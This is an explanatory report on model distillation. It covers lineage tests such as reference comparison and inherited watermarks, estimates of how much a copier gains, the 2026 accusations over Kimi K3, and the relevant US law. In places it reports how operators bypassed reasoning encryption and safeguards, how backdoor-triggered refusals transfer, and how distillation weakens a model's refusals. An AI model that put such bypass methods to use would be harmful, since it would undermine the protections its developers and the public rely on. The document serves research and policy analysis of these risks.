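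Paraphrasing the teacher's text before training weakened the signal but did not remove it. Chen and Du still flagged every suspect model trained on paraphrased reasoning at a looser 5% threshold, although the scores fell into the gap between the two groups. Training the distilled shadow models on paraphrases as well restored a clear separation.

### Comparing a model with its predecessor

An investigator can avoid training any models if the suspect's developer has published an earlier version. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, ask whose writing the new version has come to find more predictable. They collect answers from several possible teachers and compute, for each answer *y* to a prompt *x*,

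$$f = \ell_R(x,y) - \ell_S(x,y)$$

where ℓ is the average improbability of the answer's words, *R* is the earlier version (the reference) and *S* is the suspect. The teacher with the highest average *f* is the most likely source.

An invented example shows why the earlier version is necessary.

| Author of the text | Improbability to earlier version | Improbability to suspect | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
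| Teacher A | 1.50 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Teacher B | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 |

Teacher A is a better candidate than Teacher B because only A's text is much more predictable to the suspect model than it was to the suspect's predecessor. B's text is more predictable to the suspect than A's, but this was also true of the predecessor, perhaps because B writes in short, plain sentences.

Rawat and colleagues first tested the method on 19 student models of 1.5 to 4 billion parameters, which they had distilled themselves from teachers of 8, 70 and 120 billion parameters. The method identified the correct teacher from four candidates for all 19 students. Without the reference, the same measure did no better than guessing for one teacher and failed completely for the other two. In a further trial, 32 training examples were enough to rank the true teacher first.

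Rawat and colleagues then tested seven models that others had distilled from DeepSeek-R1 or its outputs, including DeepSeek's own smaller versions. The method picked R1 from ten candidates every time, although the researchers did not know the exact prompts or training recipe. Of the successful experiments, these came closest to realistic conditions, but in all seven cases the teacher was known and nobody was trying to hide it.

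The method has a serious weakness when applied to closed models, because it relies on the teacher's reasoning. When Rawat and colleagues used only R1's final answers, accuracy fell from 100% to zero. OpenAI and Anthropic do not give customers their models' full reasoning, so outsiders would struggle to test whether a model descends from o1 or Claude, though the companies could run the test themselves. The method was also less reliable when unusual instructions changed the teacher's style. It then identified the right teacher for only half the students, rising to three-quarters after the investigators supplied examples of the student's own writing.

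Identifying the most likely teacher is also easier than deciding whether there was one, because some candidate will always rank first, even if the suspect learned from none of them. Rawat and colleagues therefore require the top candidate to beat the second by a minimum margin, which they set using students whose teachers they know. When that calibration included other students of the same teacher, the test detected 13 of the 19 students and produced no false accusations. It still detected 13 when the calibration included no students of that teacher, but it wrongly identified another candidate in 5 of 19 cases when the true teacher was removed from the list. An accuser that has never measured its own model's influence on known students would be closer to this second situation.

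Rawat and colleagues also applied the method to three models with disputed or unknown histories. For QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, they used its November 2024 preview as the reference. DeepSeek-R1 ranked clearly first, and the dates fit, since R1 appeared in January 2025 and QwQ-32B in March. For DeepSeek-R1, OpenAI's o1 and the QwQ preview both ranked near the top. The reference was a much smaller and earlier DeepSeek model, so the comparison also picked up everything else DeepSeek had changed between the two models.

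The third case shows how such results can mislead. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has no published predecessor of a similar kind, so the reference was GPT-2 XL, which is several years older. The leading candidates for its teacher were DeepSeek-R1 and the QwQ preview. Taken literally, this would mean OpenAI had distilled Chinese models. Rawat and colleagues call this result highly uncertain and point out that R1 and QwQ may carry traces of o1, another plausible teacher for gpt-oss. They describe all three results as preliminary. One of them works at OpenAI, which also helped fund the research.

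Rawat and colleagues also noticed that o1 and a later model, o3, use unusual typographical characters more often than other models do. Four students they distilled from o1 showed the same pattern, scoring between 0.057 and 0.073 on their measure, while the highest score among models with no expected link to o1 was 0.037. DeepSeek-R1 scored much higher, at 0.94, but that score again depends on the older reference model. They treat the characters as a cue rather than as evidence in their own right.

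### Comparing the suspect's answers with the teacher's

An investigator who has no usable predecessor and can't afford to train shadow models can measure how closely the suspect model (the student) agrees with the alleged teacher. The method in *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (Shi, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) requires only the student's weights and paid access to the candidate teachers. The investigator uses the weights to build artificial inputs on which the student is confident, since these are likely to resemble its training data. The investigator then gives the same inputs to each candidate and picks the one whose outputs are closest to the student's.

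Shi and colleagues tested their method only on image models. Among small image classifiers, it identified the right teacher up to 89% of the time with four candidates, and up to 79% on a harder dataset with three. For ten text-to-image models, it was right every time once it had 50 inputs. But when training gave less than half its weight to matching the teacher, a student could be as close to an unrelated model as to its own teacher. A lab that mixes a rival's answers with a large amount of its own data might produce such a student. Shi and colleagues leave language models to future work, so their results cannot support an accusation that a language model was distilled from another.

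Huang and colleagues reverse the comparison by using the teacher to score the suspect's answers. An investigator puts 200 questions to the suspect and uses the teacher to calculate the probability of each answer. Four unrelated models answer the same questions, and the investigator subtracts the teacher's average score for their answers so that easy questions don't count as evidence. The test flags the suspect if its answers consistently score higher than those of the unrelated models.

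The test detected 33% of distilled models at a 1% false-positive rate, using students of 1 to 4 billion parameters and teachers of 8 to 12 billion. Changing the suspected model's instructions, its sampling settings or the documents supplied to it reduced the detection rate to between 10% and 19%. An investigator controls these settings when the weights are open, so 33% is the more relevant figure. Querying a suspected model costs less than a dollar in commercial fees.

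### Watermarks that a student inherits

A developer that expects others to distil its model can mark the model's text in advance. In a common scheme, a secret key and the last few words determine a "green list" containing half the vocabulary, and the model slightly favours words on the list. The list changes at every step, so readers don't notice the mark. A student model trained on enough of this text also comes to slightly favour the same words in the same contexts, and only someone who holds the key can check for this.

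The test measures how much of the student's probability falls on green words. An unmarked model should average one half. If the average over *n* different contexts is *g*, then Xu, Kirchenbauer and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, show that the chance of an innocent model scoring this high is at most

$$p = e^{-2n(g-0.5)^2}$$

If a student puts 52% of its probability on green words, the formula gives 0.45 over 1,000 contexts, which is no evidence, and 0.0003 over 10,000. A very weak preference can become strong evidence if the investigator checks enough text. Open weights help because the investigator can read the probabilities directly instead of sampling words and counting them.

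A stronger mark makes the teacher's answers worse. Xu, Kirchenbauer and colleagues reduce this damage by using a small model as a stand-in for the unknown student and mainly boosting green words to which it already gives a high probability, because a student will learn those most easily. With a 7-billion-parameter teacher and 3-billion-parameter students, this lowered the p-value on school mathematics problems from 0.09 to 0.01, with the teacher answering equally well. Both methods became weaker as the share of marked text in the training data fell. Detection could therefore be harder if a developer marks only its answers to suspicious accounts, since a lab may mix those with unmarked text.

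The largest study of inherited watermarks, Meta's *Watermark Basins* (Chang, Elsahar and colleagues, 2026), trained 1,200 students for each of three watermark settings, using 24 model designs with 135 million to 8.2 billion parameters. Its test needs only text from the suspect model. The test calculates how a separate clean model's weights would have to change to make that text more probable. It repeats this for text the teacher generated under its real key and under 999 decoy keys it never used in practice. After removing the changes that ordinary clean models have in common, it checks which key's text gives a change closest in direction to the suspect's. If the real key matches more closely than all 999 decoys, the p-value is 1 in 1,000.

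At that threshold, the test detected 79% of students under the easiest watermark setting and 45% under the hardest. An older test that counts favoured words detected 29% and 1.3%, respectively, under the same settings. Most of the students it missed had also learned little mathematics from the teacher.

The test can still miss the watermark. In the hardest setting, it did no better than chance when 10% or less of the training text was watermarked, and its detection rate passed 90% only when at least three-quarters was (at a looser 1% false-positive rate). The test also detected little outside the subject used for distillation. When Chang and colleagues questioned student models distilled on mathematics about code or general conversation, it mostly found no watermark.

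The mark was still readable after compression that left the student usable and after further training by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. Ordinary fine-tuning on clean text hid it much more effectively. At the 1% threshold and in the easiest setting, the detection rate fell from 100% to 16% after fine-tuning on multilingual mathematics and to 1% after fine-tuning on general reasoning.

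Open weights make a large difference in those cases. A second test, which measures the student's probabilities on the text it learned from, still identified 97% and 82% of the same students. An accuser would need good records as well as the weights, because it would have to know which of its model's answers the student learned from.

A behaviour can also serve as the mark. In *Asking Back*, Yang, Ghasemian and colleagues (2026) instructed a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to end its answers with a follow-up question, then trained 63 students of about a billion parameters on various versions of its output. Students from Google's Gemma family asked such questions at 89% of the teacher's rate, compared with 81% for the OLMo family and 45% for the Qwen family. The mark is easy to test for, but a lab could also easily spot it and delete the questions before training. Many assistants ask follow-up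 questions anyway, and without a secret key an investigator cannot calculate the exact chance of an innocent match.

Watermarks can't settle the main accusations of 2026. According to Chang and colleagues, Anthropic watermarks the text of Claude models released from August 2026 onwards, and the traffic it counted in its two reports came from earlier models. In later cases, a positive result would show that the student model was trained on marked text, but not how the lab obtained it. The lab might have collected it through fraudulent accounts, or downloaded a public dataset that someone else had built from Claude's answers. A little stray web text is a less likely explanation, because the test requires a lot of marked text.

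### When a model calls itself Claude or ChatGPT

A model's own statements about its origin are much weaker evidence than the statistical tests, though people often cite them as proof, as they did when Moonshot's Kimi K3 reportedly identified itself as Claude. A language model has no access to the history of its training. When someone asks its name, it gives whatever answer its training made likely. The web contains many conversations in which an assistant answers "I am ChatGPT", and a model trained on enough of them may give the same answer even if its developer never queried OpenAI's models.

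In material accompanying its 2025 *Nature* paper on R1, DeepSeek wrote that it trained the underlying model, V3-Base, on ordinary web pages and e-books and did not deliberately include synthetic text. It acknowledged that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, and that V3-Base might have gained knowledge from them indirectly.

Outsiders cannot check DeepSeek's explanation without the training data, and DeepSeek has an obvious interest in the answer. The explanation covers only the first stage of training, so it does not address OpenAI's allegation about DeepSeek employees' accounts. But recent web text does contain chatbot output, which affects every developer that trains on it. Such output explains a general resemblance to ChatGPT better than a specific resemblance to o1, because o1 was released in September 2024 and its answers had little time to spread before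 R1's release in January 2025.

A model can also pick up another model's habits innocently, or at least less directly, through public datasets. People regularly publish collections of model-written answers for others to train on. Among the models that Rawat and colleagues studied, s1.1-32B learned from text generated by DeepSeek-R1, and X-Coder learned to program from several reasoning models' answers to questions written by OpenAI's o3-mini. A model trained on such a collection may inherit habits from the models of companies its developer has never dealt with.

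A chat service can also use the wrong name for reasons unrelated to training. The operator may have told the model to use that name, or may be forwarding questions to another company's model, as Anthropic accuses Moonshot of doing with Claude. Investigators can rule out both by running the downloaded weights on their own computer without any instructions. If the model still calls itself Claude, its training data probably contained text in which an assistant used that name, but investigators still have to find out where that text came from. A correct name doesn't rule out descent from another model, since a developer can easily teach a model what to call itself.

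### How often an accusation would be right

Even a good test can produce many false accusations if few of the tested models are copies. Suppose a test detects every copy and wrongly flags 2% of other models. If 200 of 1,000 tested models are copies, the test flags all 200 and 16 of the other 800, so a flagged model has a 93% chance (200/216) of being a copy. If only 20 of the 1,000 are copies, the test flags all 20 and about 20 others, so an accusation is right only about half the time.

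The general formula, with π for the share of suspects that are guilty, *d* for the share of guilty models the test catches and *a* for the share of innocent ones it wrongly flags, is

$$P(\text{guilty} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi)a}$$

Applying it to the rates from the experiments shows how widely the tests differ.

| Test | Guilty models caught | Innocent models flagged | Confidence if 1 in 5 is guilty | Confidence if 1 in 50 is guilty |
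|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow models, taking the 2% limit as the error rate (Chen and Du) | 100% | 2% | 93% | 51% |
| Watermark, easiest setting (Chang and colleagues) | 79% | 0.1% | 99% | 94% |
| Teacher judges the suspect's answers (Huang and colleagues) | 33% | 1% | 89% | 40% |
| Predecessor comparison, no calibration on that teacher (Rawat and colleagues) | 68% | 26% | 39% | 5% |

A positive result from the watermark test is the most reliable evidence of descent because the test so rarely flags an unrelated model, though it misses a fifth of derived ones. A low false-positive rate usually matters more to an accuser than a high detection rate, while missed cases matter more to a company trying to clear its name. If one suspect model in five is derived, a negative result from the test by Huang and colleagues lowers the probability of descent only from 20% to about 15%.

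These percentages probably overstate how well the tests would work in a real dispute. They come from student models with at most 8.2 billion parameters, usually trained from one teacher with a simple recipe. A frontier developer trains a model in many stages, on text from many sources, and nobody has measured how often any of these tests wrongly flags such a model as a descendant.

Repeated testing raises the risk of a false accusation. An investigator who runs a test with a 2% error rate on 50 innocent models should expect one false accusation on average, and has a 64% chance of at least one. The same problem arises when someone checks one model against 50 possible teachers, or tries several tests and reports only the one with a striking result. An accuser should therefore disclose how many models, teachers and tests it tried. Two positive results are also weaker evidence than they seem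 if both could come from the same innocent cause, such as a public dataset containing the teacher's answers.

The starting share of guilty suspects is a judgement that other evidence can change. A model picked at random from a download site is very unlikely to be a secret copy of Claude. But if account records already put the chance that a particular lab distilled Claude at 50%, a positive result from the 2% test raises it to 98%. The test is most informative when the investigator chose the suspect for independent reasons and set the threshold before looking at the result.

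## Estimating how much a model gained from what was taken

A lineage test can show that one model learned from another, but not how much. A lab might train on millions of Claude's answers and end up with a model hardly better than the one it would have built anyway, or train on a thousand and save months of work. Anthropic argues that illicit distillation gives labs frontier abilities for a fraction of the time, computing power and cost of developing them. Checking that claim requires an estimate of what the lab would have built without the taken data.

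### The comparison that would settle it

Someone would have to train the model twice, from the same starting weights and with the same recipe and computing power, and include the taken data in only one of the two runs. If *A* is the model's score on a test, the gain is

$$\Delta = A(\text{own data} + \text{taken data}) - A(\text{own data} + \text{substitute})$$

The substitute is whatever the lab would have used without access to the other model. That could be nothing, but a lab that can't query Claude can still collect answers from its own models or a free open-weight model, or pay people to write them. The scores below are invented to show how much the choice of substitute affects the estimate.

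| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 40 |
| The lab's own training | 62 |
| Own training plus an open-weight model's answers | 66 |
| Own training plus Claude's answers | 68 |

The finished model scores 28 points higher than the starting model, but Claude's answers account for only 6 of those points, or 2 if the lab would otherwise have used the open-weight model. Even those 2 points could be due to chance, since a score of 68% on a 500-question test has a sampling error of about 2 points.

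Some of the benefit may not come from the teacher's knowledge. *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (2025) found that random controls often matched or exceeded the accuracy gains credited to distillation. Where the student did learn from its teacher, it picked up the teacher's mistakes disproportionately. A strict experiment therefore needs a run with a random control as well as a run without the taken data.

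The gain can be measured in time as well as in test points. A lab that would have needed three more months to reach the same score without Claude has gained three months, which may matter more to it than a few points.

Only the releasing developer has the data to run this comparison on its actual model, and repeating a training run of that size would be extremely expensive. Researchers have run versions of the comparison on much smaller models.

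### From copying style to copying reasoning

In 2023, distillation looked like a poor way to catch up with a leading lab. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned open models of up to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. Human raters at first judged the results to be about as good as ChatGPT. More careful tests showed that the fine-tuned models had learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style but had closed little or none of the gap in ability, except on tasks the training data covered heavily. Starting from a better base model helped much more than adding ChatGPT answers.

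Reasoning traces changed this in 2025, because they show a student model the steps as well as the result. DeepSeek's paper on R1 compared two ways of training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model scored 47% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, after reinforcement learning alone, which strengthens a model's successful attempts. The same base model scored 72.6% after fine-tuning on R1's output.

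A model can gain a lot from very few traces. For *s1* (2025), Muennighoff and colleagues fine-tuned another 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 carefully chosen questions with reasoning from Google's Gemini. The number of AIME problems it solved rose from 8 to 15 out of 30. Training on all 59,000 examples they had collected raised the score only to 16.

These results compare distillation against either no further training or reinforcement learning. A serious lab would probably use both methods, so the more useful comparison is between reinforcement learning alone and reinforcement learning after distillation. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) trained models on the same mathematics questions using distillation alone, reinforcement learning alone, and distillation followed by reinforcement learning. Reinforcement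 learning alone beat distillation alone in almost every case, and the combination beat both.

The first of those findings conflicts with DeepSeek's. One likely reason is that DeepSeek's teacher was a frontier model with 671 billion parameters, while the teacher used by Javaheri and colleagues had 14 billion. A student model can gain more when its teacher is much better than the student could become by training without a teacher.

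The combination works well because reinforcement learning needs some successes to build on. If a model has probability *p* of solving a problem in one attempt, its chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

Suppose *p*, the chance that a model solves a problem in one attempt, is 0.001. In eight attempts, the chance of any success is 0.8%, so reinforcement learning almost never has a correct answer to strengthen. If distillation raises *p* to 0.05, the chance becomes 34%. Javaheri and colleagues observed this pattern in their models. Reinforcement learning improved first-attempt accuracy more than distillation did, while distillation did more to raise the chance of success over many attempts. Later reinforcement learning could turn that gain into first-attempt accuracy.

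They also found that the taken material need not be very good. In one experiment they deliberately corrupted the teacher's traces, enough to lower the teacher's accuracy by 10% or 30%. Students trained on these traces at first did worse than normal students. After reinforcement learning they had almost caught up, and they did better than a student trained without distillation. Summaries of a teacher's reasoning, which are all that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google normally show customers, were also about as useful as the full traces after reinforcement learning. An original developer that hides its traces therefore can't assume that a distiller gained little.

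A student model that is already capable may gain nothing from distillation. *DistillGuard* (2026) reports on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that its developer had already trained to follow instructions. After distillation from a newer 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, its score on 500 mathematics problems went from 68.4% to 67.8%, a difference of three problems. Its coding score fell by three points and its conversation score rose slightly. When the training data contained answers without reasoning, the mathematics score fell to 31.4%. The teacher and student were both Qwen models and had probably already learned much of the same material, so a student from another company might gain more.

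The gain also depends on how a lab selects its data. *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) trained students on output that the teacher had altered to make it less useful for training. Students that gave more weight to the most helpful examples reached roughly 50% higher accuracy than students that weighted every example equally. Given this result and those from *s1*, the number of exchanges is a poor guide to the gain, because a lab with a thousand well-chosen traces could benefit more than one with a hundred thousand carelessly chosen ones.

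All of these experiments used models far smaller than those in dispute. Javaheri and colleagues had the resources to run the combined training only on models of up to 3 billion parameters, and Kimi K3 is more than 900 times larger. The experiments also measure only imitation, while some labs allegedly used Claude in other ways. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a rubric to provide the reward for reinforcement learning. A model trained this way might have gained a lot from Claude without copying any of its answers.

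### Dangerous abilities and safeguards

Anthropic also says that, in its own research, a model distilled from a frontier model could help achieve dangerous capabilities, including biological and cyber ones, even when the harvested exchanges contained little about those subjects. It attributes this to general reasoning ability, which affects nearly every task, so a student model that acquires it improves in areas the distiller never targeted. This is plausible, but Anthropic gives no scores and does not describe the models, the tests or the comparison group.

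*Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026), the closest published experiment, found that training open models on a frontier model's harmless answers closed as much as 38.8% of the gap with the frontier model on one measure of chemical-weapons tasks, while control training had little or no benefit. The harmless answers were also about chemistry, so the result supports a narrower claim than Anthropic's, which also covers transcripts that have little to do with the dangerous subject. The experiment did not test biology or cyber ability.

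Other experiments show that some traits can pass through unrelated text. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) describes student models that picked up benchmark-related behaviour from number sequences written by their teacher. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) builds on the 2025 discovery of "subliminal learning", in which a student acquires a teacher's hidden traits from data unrelated to them. But in the 2025 experiments, the effect disappeared when teacher and student had different base models, so it probably can't explain how a Chinese model would gain Claude's abilities.

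Anthropic's account of Zhipu suggests that at least one lab deliberately sought cyber skills rather than relying on them to arrive as a by-product. Anthropic says that before releasing GLM-5.3, Zhipu's researchers built hacking exercises from public vulnerability data and collected solutions from another US lab's top model. According to Ruberry, Anthropic has also warned that GLM-5.3 rivals its own Claude Mythos in hacking ability. If so, both the targeted collection and Zhipu's own work could account for some of that ability.

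Anthropic also says that Claude's safeguards do not transfer to a distilled model. That is true of its filters, which run separately from the model, so training on Claude's answers can't copy them. It is less clear for refusals, which Claude learned in training and a distilled model could in principle imitate.

A student model trained only on a teacher's text seems to acquire few behaviours that the text rarely shows. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* tested teachers trained to refuse whenever a hidden trigger appeared in the prompt. The teachers did so almost perfectly, but students trained on their text inherited little of this behaviour, while students trained on their probabilities could inherit much more. Ordinary refusals don't depend on a hidden trigger, but they too appear only in response to certain prompts, so a lab harvesting answers to coding problems will collect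 few examples of them.

Distillation can also weaken refusals a student already has. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that distilling on harmless tasks made students from several model families more useful but also more likely to comply with harmful requests. The fixed wording placed around each training example made the problem worse. All the experiments fine-tuned only a small set of added weights, and automated judges scored the results, so the size of the effect in a full training run is uncertain.

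These findings support Anthropic's claims about the transfer of safeguards more strongly than its claims about the transfer of dangerous abilities. They don't show that every distilled model is unsafe, because a developer can train the model to refuse harmful requests after distillation.

### Kimi K3 and the accusations against it

The most prominent dispute over the size of the gain concerns Kimi K3. Moonshot launched it as a paid service on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish the weights. *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (Gordon, 2026) reports Moonshot's claim that K3 performed "competitively" with Claude Fable 5, then the most advanced widely available AI model. Independent scores largely supported this claim. *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works* reports that K3 scored 57 on an index of nine tests compiled by the firm Artificial Analysis,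 behind Fable 5 at 60 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 59. The best earlier open-weight model, Zhipu's GLM-5.2, scored 51.

Six days after the launch, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Fable on a large scale to build K3. Noqta's *White House Accuses Moonshot AI of Stealing Anthropic's Fable Model* (2026) describes this as the first time a senior US official named both a Chinese lab and the American model it allegedly took from. The administration also threatened sanctions.

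China's commerce ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models. *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, a translation with commentary by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, calls this the first direct Chinese government response to the claims about K3. Moonshot did not respond to Scientific American's request for comment for *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*.

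OpenAI was more cautious than the White House at first. Its president, Greg Brockman, told Bloomberg that week that K3 was "pretty good" and that it was "too early" to tell whether Moonshot had trained it on OpenAI's outputs, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*. OpenAI made its own accusation on 30 September.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
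|---|---|
| Before 12 June | Fable 5 is available to the public |
| 12 June | US export controls force Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns; OpenAI first notices low-level extraction of its models' reasoning |
| 16 July | Moonshot launches K3 as a paid service |
| 22 July | Kratsios accuses Moonshot of distilling Fable |
| 24–25 July | OpenAI sees 16,000 suspicious prompts |
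| 27 July | Moonshot publishes K3's weights |
| 28 July | OpenAI says it has fully stopped the activity |
| 30 September | OpenAI attributes a "core cluster" of the activity to people working for Moonshot |

Kimi K3's published weights fill 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). Their licence is stricter than the one for K2, Moonshot's previous generation, which required very large commercial users to display the model's name. K3's licence requires a company that sells access to models to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use if the company and its affiliates have combined revenue above $20 million over 12 months. Moonshot calls K3 "open weight" rather than open source.

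### OpenAI's evidence and the date of the release

OpenAI says the operators copied encrypted reasoning from one conversation and got the model to write it out in plain text in another. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, notes that OpenAI gave no technical evidence for linking the activity to Moonshot and declined to provide more "for security reasons". OpenAI was also unsure whether all the activity was connected. Anthropic had accused Moonshot of using essentially the same technique on Claude, which makes OpenAI's attribution more plausible, though DeepSeek allegedly used it too.

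The dates make this activity a poor explanation for K3. Moonshot launched the model on 16 July, when OpenAI had seen only early, low-level activity. The 16,000 prompts came more than a week later, two or three days before Moonshot published the weights. Unless Moonshot replaced the model after launch, most of this material arrived too late to train it. OpenAI's September accusation is compatible with Brockman's earlier caution, because it concerns what Moonshot's people took in July rather than what K3 learned.

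The material could have helped a later model. 16,000 prompts is far fewer than the millions Anthropic counted, but *s1* showed that a thousand good reasoning traces can improve a smaller model. One model that could have benefited is Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot later launched, promising to publish the weights by 4 November (Willison, 2026).

### Whether Moonshot had time to use Fable

Fable's earlier release answers a natural objection to Kratsios's claim, which is that Fable had been public for only about two weeks when K3 appeared. That count starts from Fable's return, which Lawfare dates to 1 July, 15 days before K3's launch. Fable must have been in use before the government imposed the controls, because according to Gordon it imposed them after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable's safeguards.

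The Executive Brief's *Kimi K2.7-Code claims 30% fewer thinking tokens, but independent checks raise doubts*, online by 13 June, confirms this. It reports that a researcher, Elliot Arledge, ran an earlier Kimi model against Fable 5 on a public programming benchmark and posted the full logs. Moonshot could in principle have collected Fable's answers during the same period and had more than a month to train on them. The two-week argument therefore doesn't prove that distillation was impossible, though Arledge's test doesn't show that Moonshot collected the answers or trained on them.

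Even the second period was long enough to collect a great deal of data, as DeepSeek's alleged two-week campaign in July shows. Turning that data into a finished model takes longer, because the lab has to filter it, train on it and test the result. Fable's answers could have entered K3 only in the later stages of training. K3's training cutoff was reportedly early 2026, which suggests that the long first stage used older material, but developers often add newer data afterwards.

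Anthropic's own account is the more serious problem for the White House. It describes the September cases as campaigns against its Opus models, which rank below Fable. It says only one distillation case involved Fable or a Mythos-class model, and the only lab it describes as targeting Fable is Zhipu, which eventually gave up. In Moonshot's case, Anthropic says the "vast majority" of relayed requests in one ten-day period went to Opus.

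That sample was only about 1.3% of the traffic Anthropic attributed to Moonshot between May and July, so it can't show which models received the rest. Moonshot might also have bought Fable transcripts from a reseller. The September advisory from US agencies repeated the claim about Fable, so the government may have evidence that Anthropic lacks or has not published. For now, the public evidence for distillation from Opus is considerably stronger than for distillation from Fable.

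Opus alone may have been useful enough. Moonshot's alleged traffic began in May. If it was spread evenly, about four-fifths of it came before K3's launch. Anthropic says Moonshot extracted Claude's reasoning from the relayed exchanges it saved, but does not say that this material went into K3.

### How much of K3 distillation could explain

Moonshot attributes K3's performance to its size and design. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, compared with one trillion for K2, and Moonshot says K3's training was about 2.5 times as efficient. One new feature, Attention Residuals, lets each layer draw selectively on earlier layers. In Moonshot's published experiments, a model with this feature matched an ordinary one while using 20% less computing power, a 1.25-fold improvement in efficiency. If the same saving held for K3, the other changes together would account for the remaining factor of two.

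Those other changes include "refined training and data recipes", a phrase that could cover distilled data. At launch, Moonshot disclosed neither its training datasets nor its methods, though it promised a technical report. Its efficiency figure therefore doesn't show how much of the gain came from engineering and how much, if any, came from distilled data. Kratsios also accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips through intermediaries in Thailand. If that is true, extra computing power would explain part of K3's performance, and distillation would explain less of it.

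Several experienced observers doubt that distillation was the main cause of Kimi K3's performance. Nathan Lambert, who previously built open models at the Allen Institute for AI, argued in Interconnects' *Kimi K3* that distillation contributed "at most to a relatively small degree". Lambert had met members of the Kimi team and thought they were solving the same problems as American developers. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, wrote that distillation could not explain away K3's performance. His view carries some weight because OpenAI is one of Moonshot's accusers.

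Both were judging mainly from K3's quality and what they knew of its makers, without comparing K3 to a version trained without American outputs. A strong model shows that its developer did many things well, but the experiments by Javaheri and colleagues suggest that distillation can also improve a model whose developer does its own reinforcement learning.

In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi gives distillation a larger role, saying it clearly contributed to the model, probably with Fable as a major source, but is far from the full explanation. The post cites the researcher Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that K3's first stage of training was about eight months behind the American frontier. thezvi puts the complete model about six months behind and thinks distillation helped its later training catch up. On these figures, the later stages recovered about two months, but no one knows how far behind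 the complete model would have been without Claude.

A preliminary, unofficial result placed K3 exactly on the trend line for Chinese models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. This is evidence against a sudden leap caused by access to Fable. It is weaker evidence against gains from distillation in general, because Chinese labs may have distilled American models throughout the period the trend covers, and K3 might have fallen below the line without distillation.

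Some people have looked for Fable's influence in K3's strengths and weaknesses. One security tester found K3 worse than Grok 4.5 on most of their hacking tests, despite its strong coding. This might be because Fable refuses many such requests, leaving K3 few answers to learn from, but Moonshot may also have left hacking out of K3's training data. K3 did well on a test of judgement in computational biology, where Fable refused most of the questions. That would fit Anthropic's theory that reasoning ability carries over to other subjects, but K3 could equally have learned biology from ordinary scientific text.

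If Anthropic's attribution is right, Moonshot collected Claude's reasoning before K3's launch in order to train its models, and studies of small models suggest that such data would probably have helped. No public evidence shows that most of K3's ability came from Claude, and K3's size and published design improvements give good reason to think that it did not. The specific claim about Fable is possible but unproven.

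To go further, an investigator would need Moonshot's training records, a breakdown of its Claude traffic by model and date, and the government's basis for naming Fable. A lineage test on the published weights could help identify the teacher but would not measure the gain. If Anthropic still has the answers it sent to the suspect accounts, it could roughly estimate the gain by training an earlier open-weight Kimi model with and without them, using the same reinforcement learning in both runs. This would not reproduce K3, but it would provide a measured difference in a dispute that now rests on impressions.

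## Deciding whether the taking broke the law

Training on another model's outputs is not unlawful in itself. Whether a taking broke the law depends mostly on how the taker obtained the outputs or weights. The size of the gain mainly affects damages. Most of the relevant law is American because the main accusers are American companies.

Courts have not yet ruled on a case like those of 2026. Sarah Tishler, a trade-secrets litigator, writes in Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* that no published decision directly addresses the issue. Anthropic had not announced a lawsuit when it made its first accusations in February, according to *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026). In March, a lawyer quoted in Bloomberg Law's *AI Will Force Trade Secret Calculus Shift, Escalate Tactics* expected test cases on AI and trade secrets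 within about six months. By early December, no suit by Anthropic, OpenAI or Google against the labs they accuse had become public.

### Breach of the terms of service

To win a contract claim, the original developer has to show that the taker accepted its terms, broke them and caused it a loss. OpenAI's terms forbid using outputs to develop "imitation frontier AI models", and Tishler notes similar restrictions in Anthropic's. SiliconANGLE (2026) adds that Anthropic's terms are meant to prevent anyone in China from using its chatbot. A lab employee who accepts such terms to open an account and then collects answers for a competing model has very probably broken them, and giving a false name does not undo the agreement.

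If the lab used a proxy service, the proxy opened the accounts and accepted the terms. The developer would then have to show that the proxy was acting for the lab. This would be easier against MiniMax, if Anthropic is right that MiniMax set up its own proxy.

A lab that only bought transcripts may have no contract with the developer. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, point out that terms of service bind only the people who deal with the company, not others who obtain the output. If a user posts a model's answers online, a competitor who never accepted the terms can train on them.

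The developer could instead sue a buyer for interference with contract, but it would have to show that the buyer knew about the reseller's contract and deliberately got the reseller to break it. A lab that commissions a set of Claude conversations fits that description fairly well. A lab that buys an existing collection can argue that the reseller had already broken its contract, although the sale might be a further breach.

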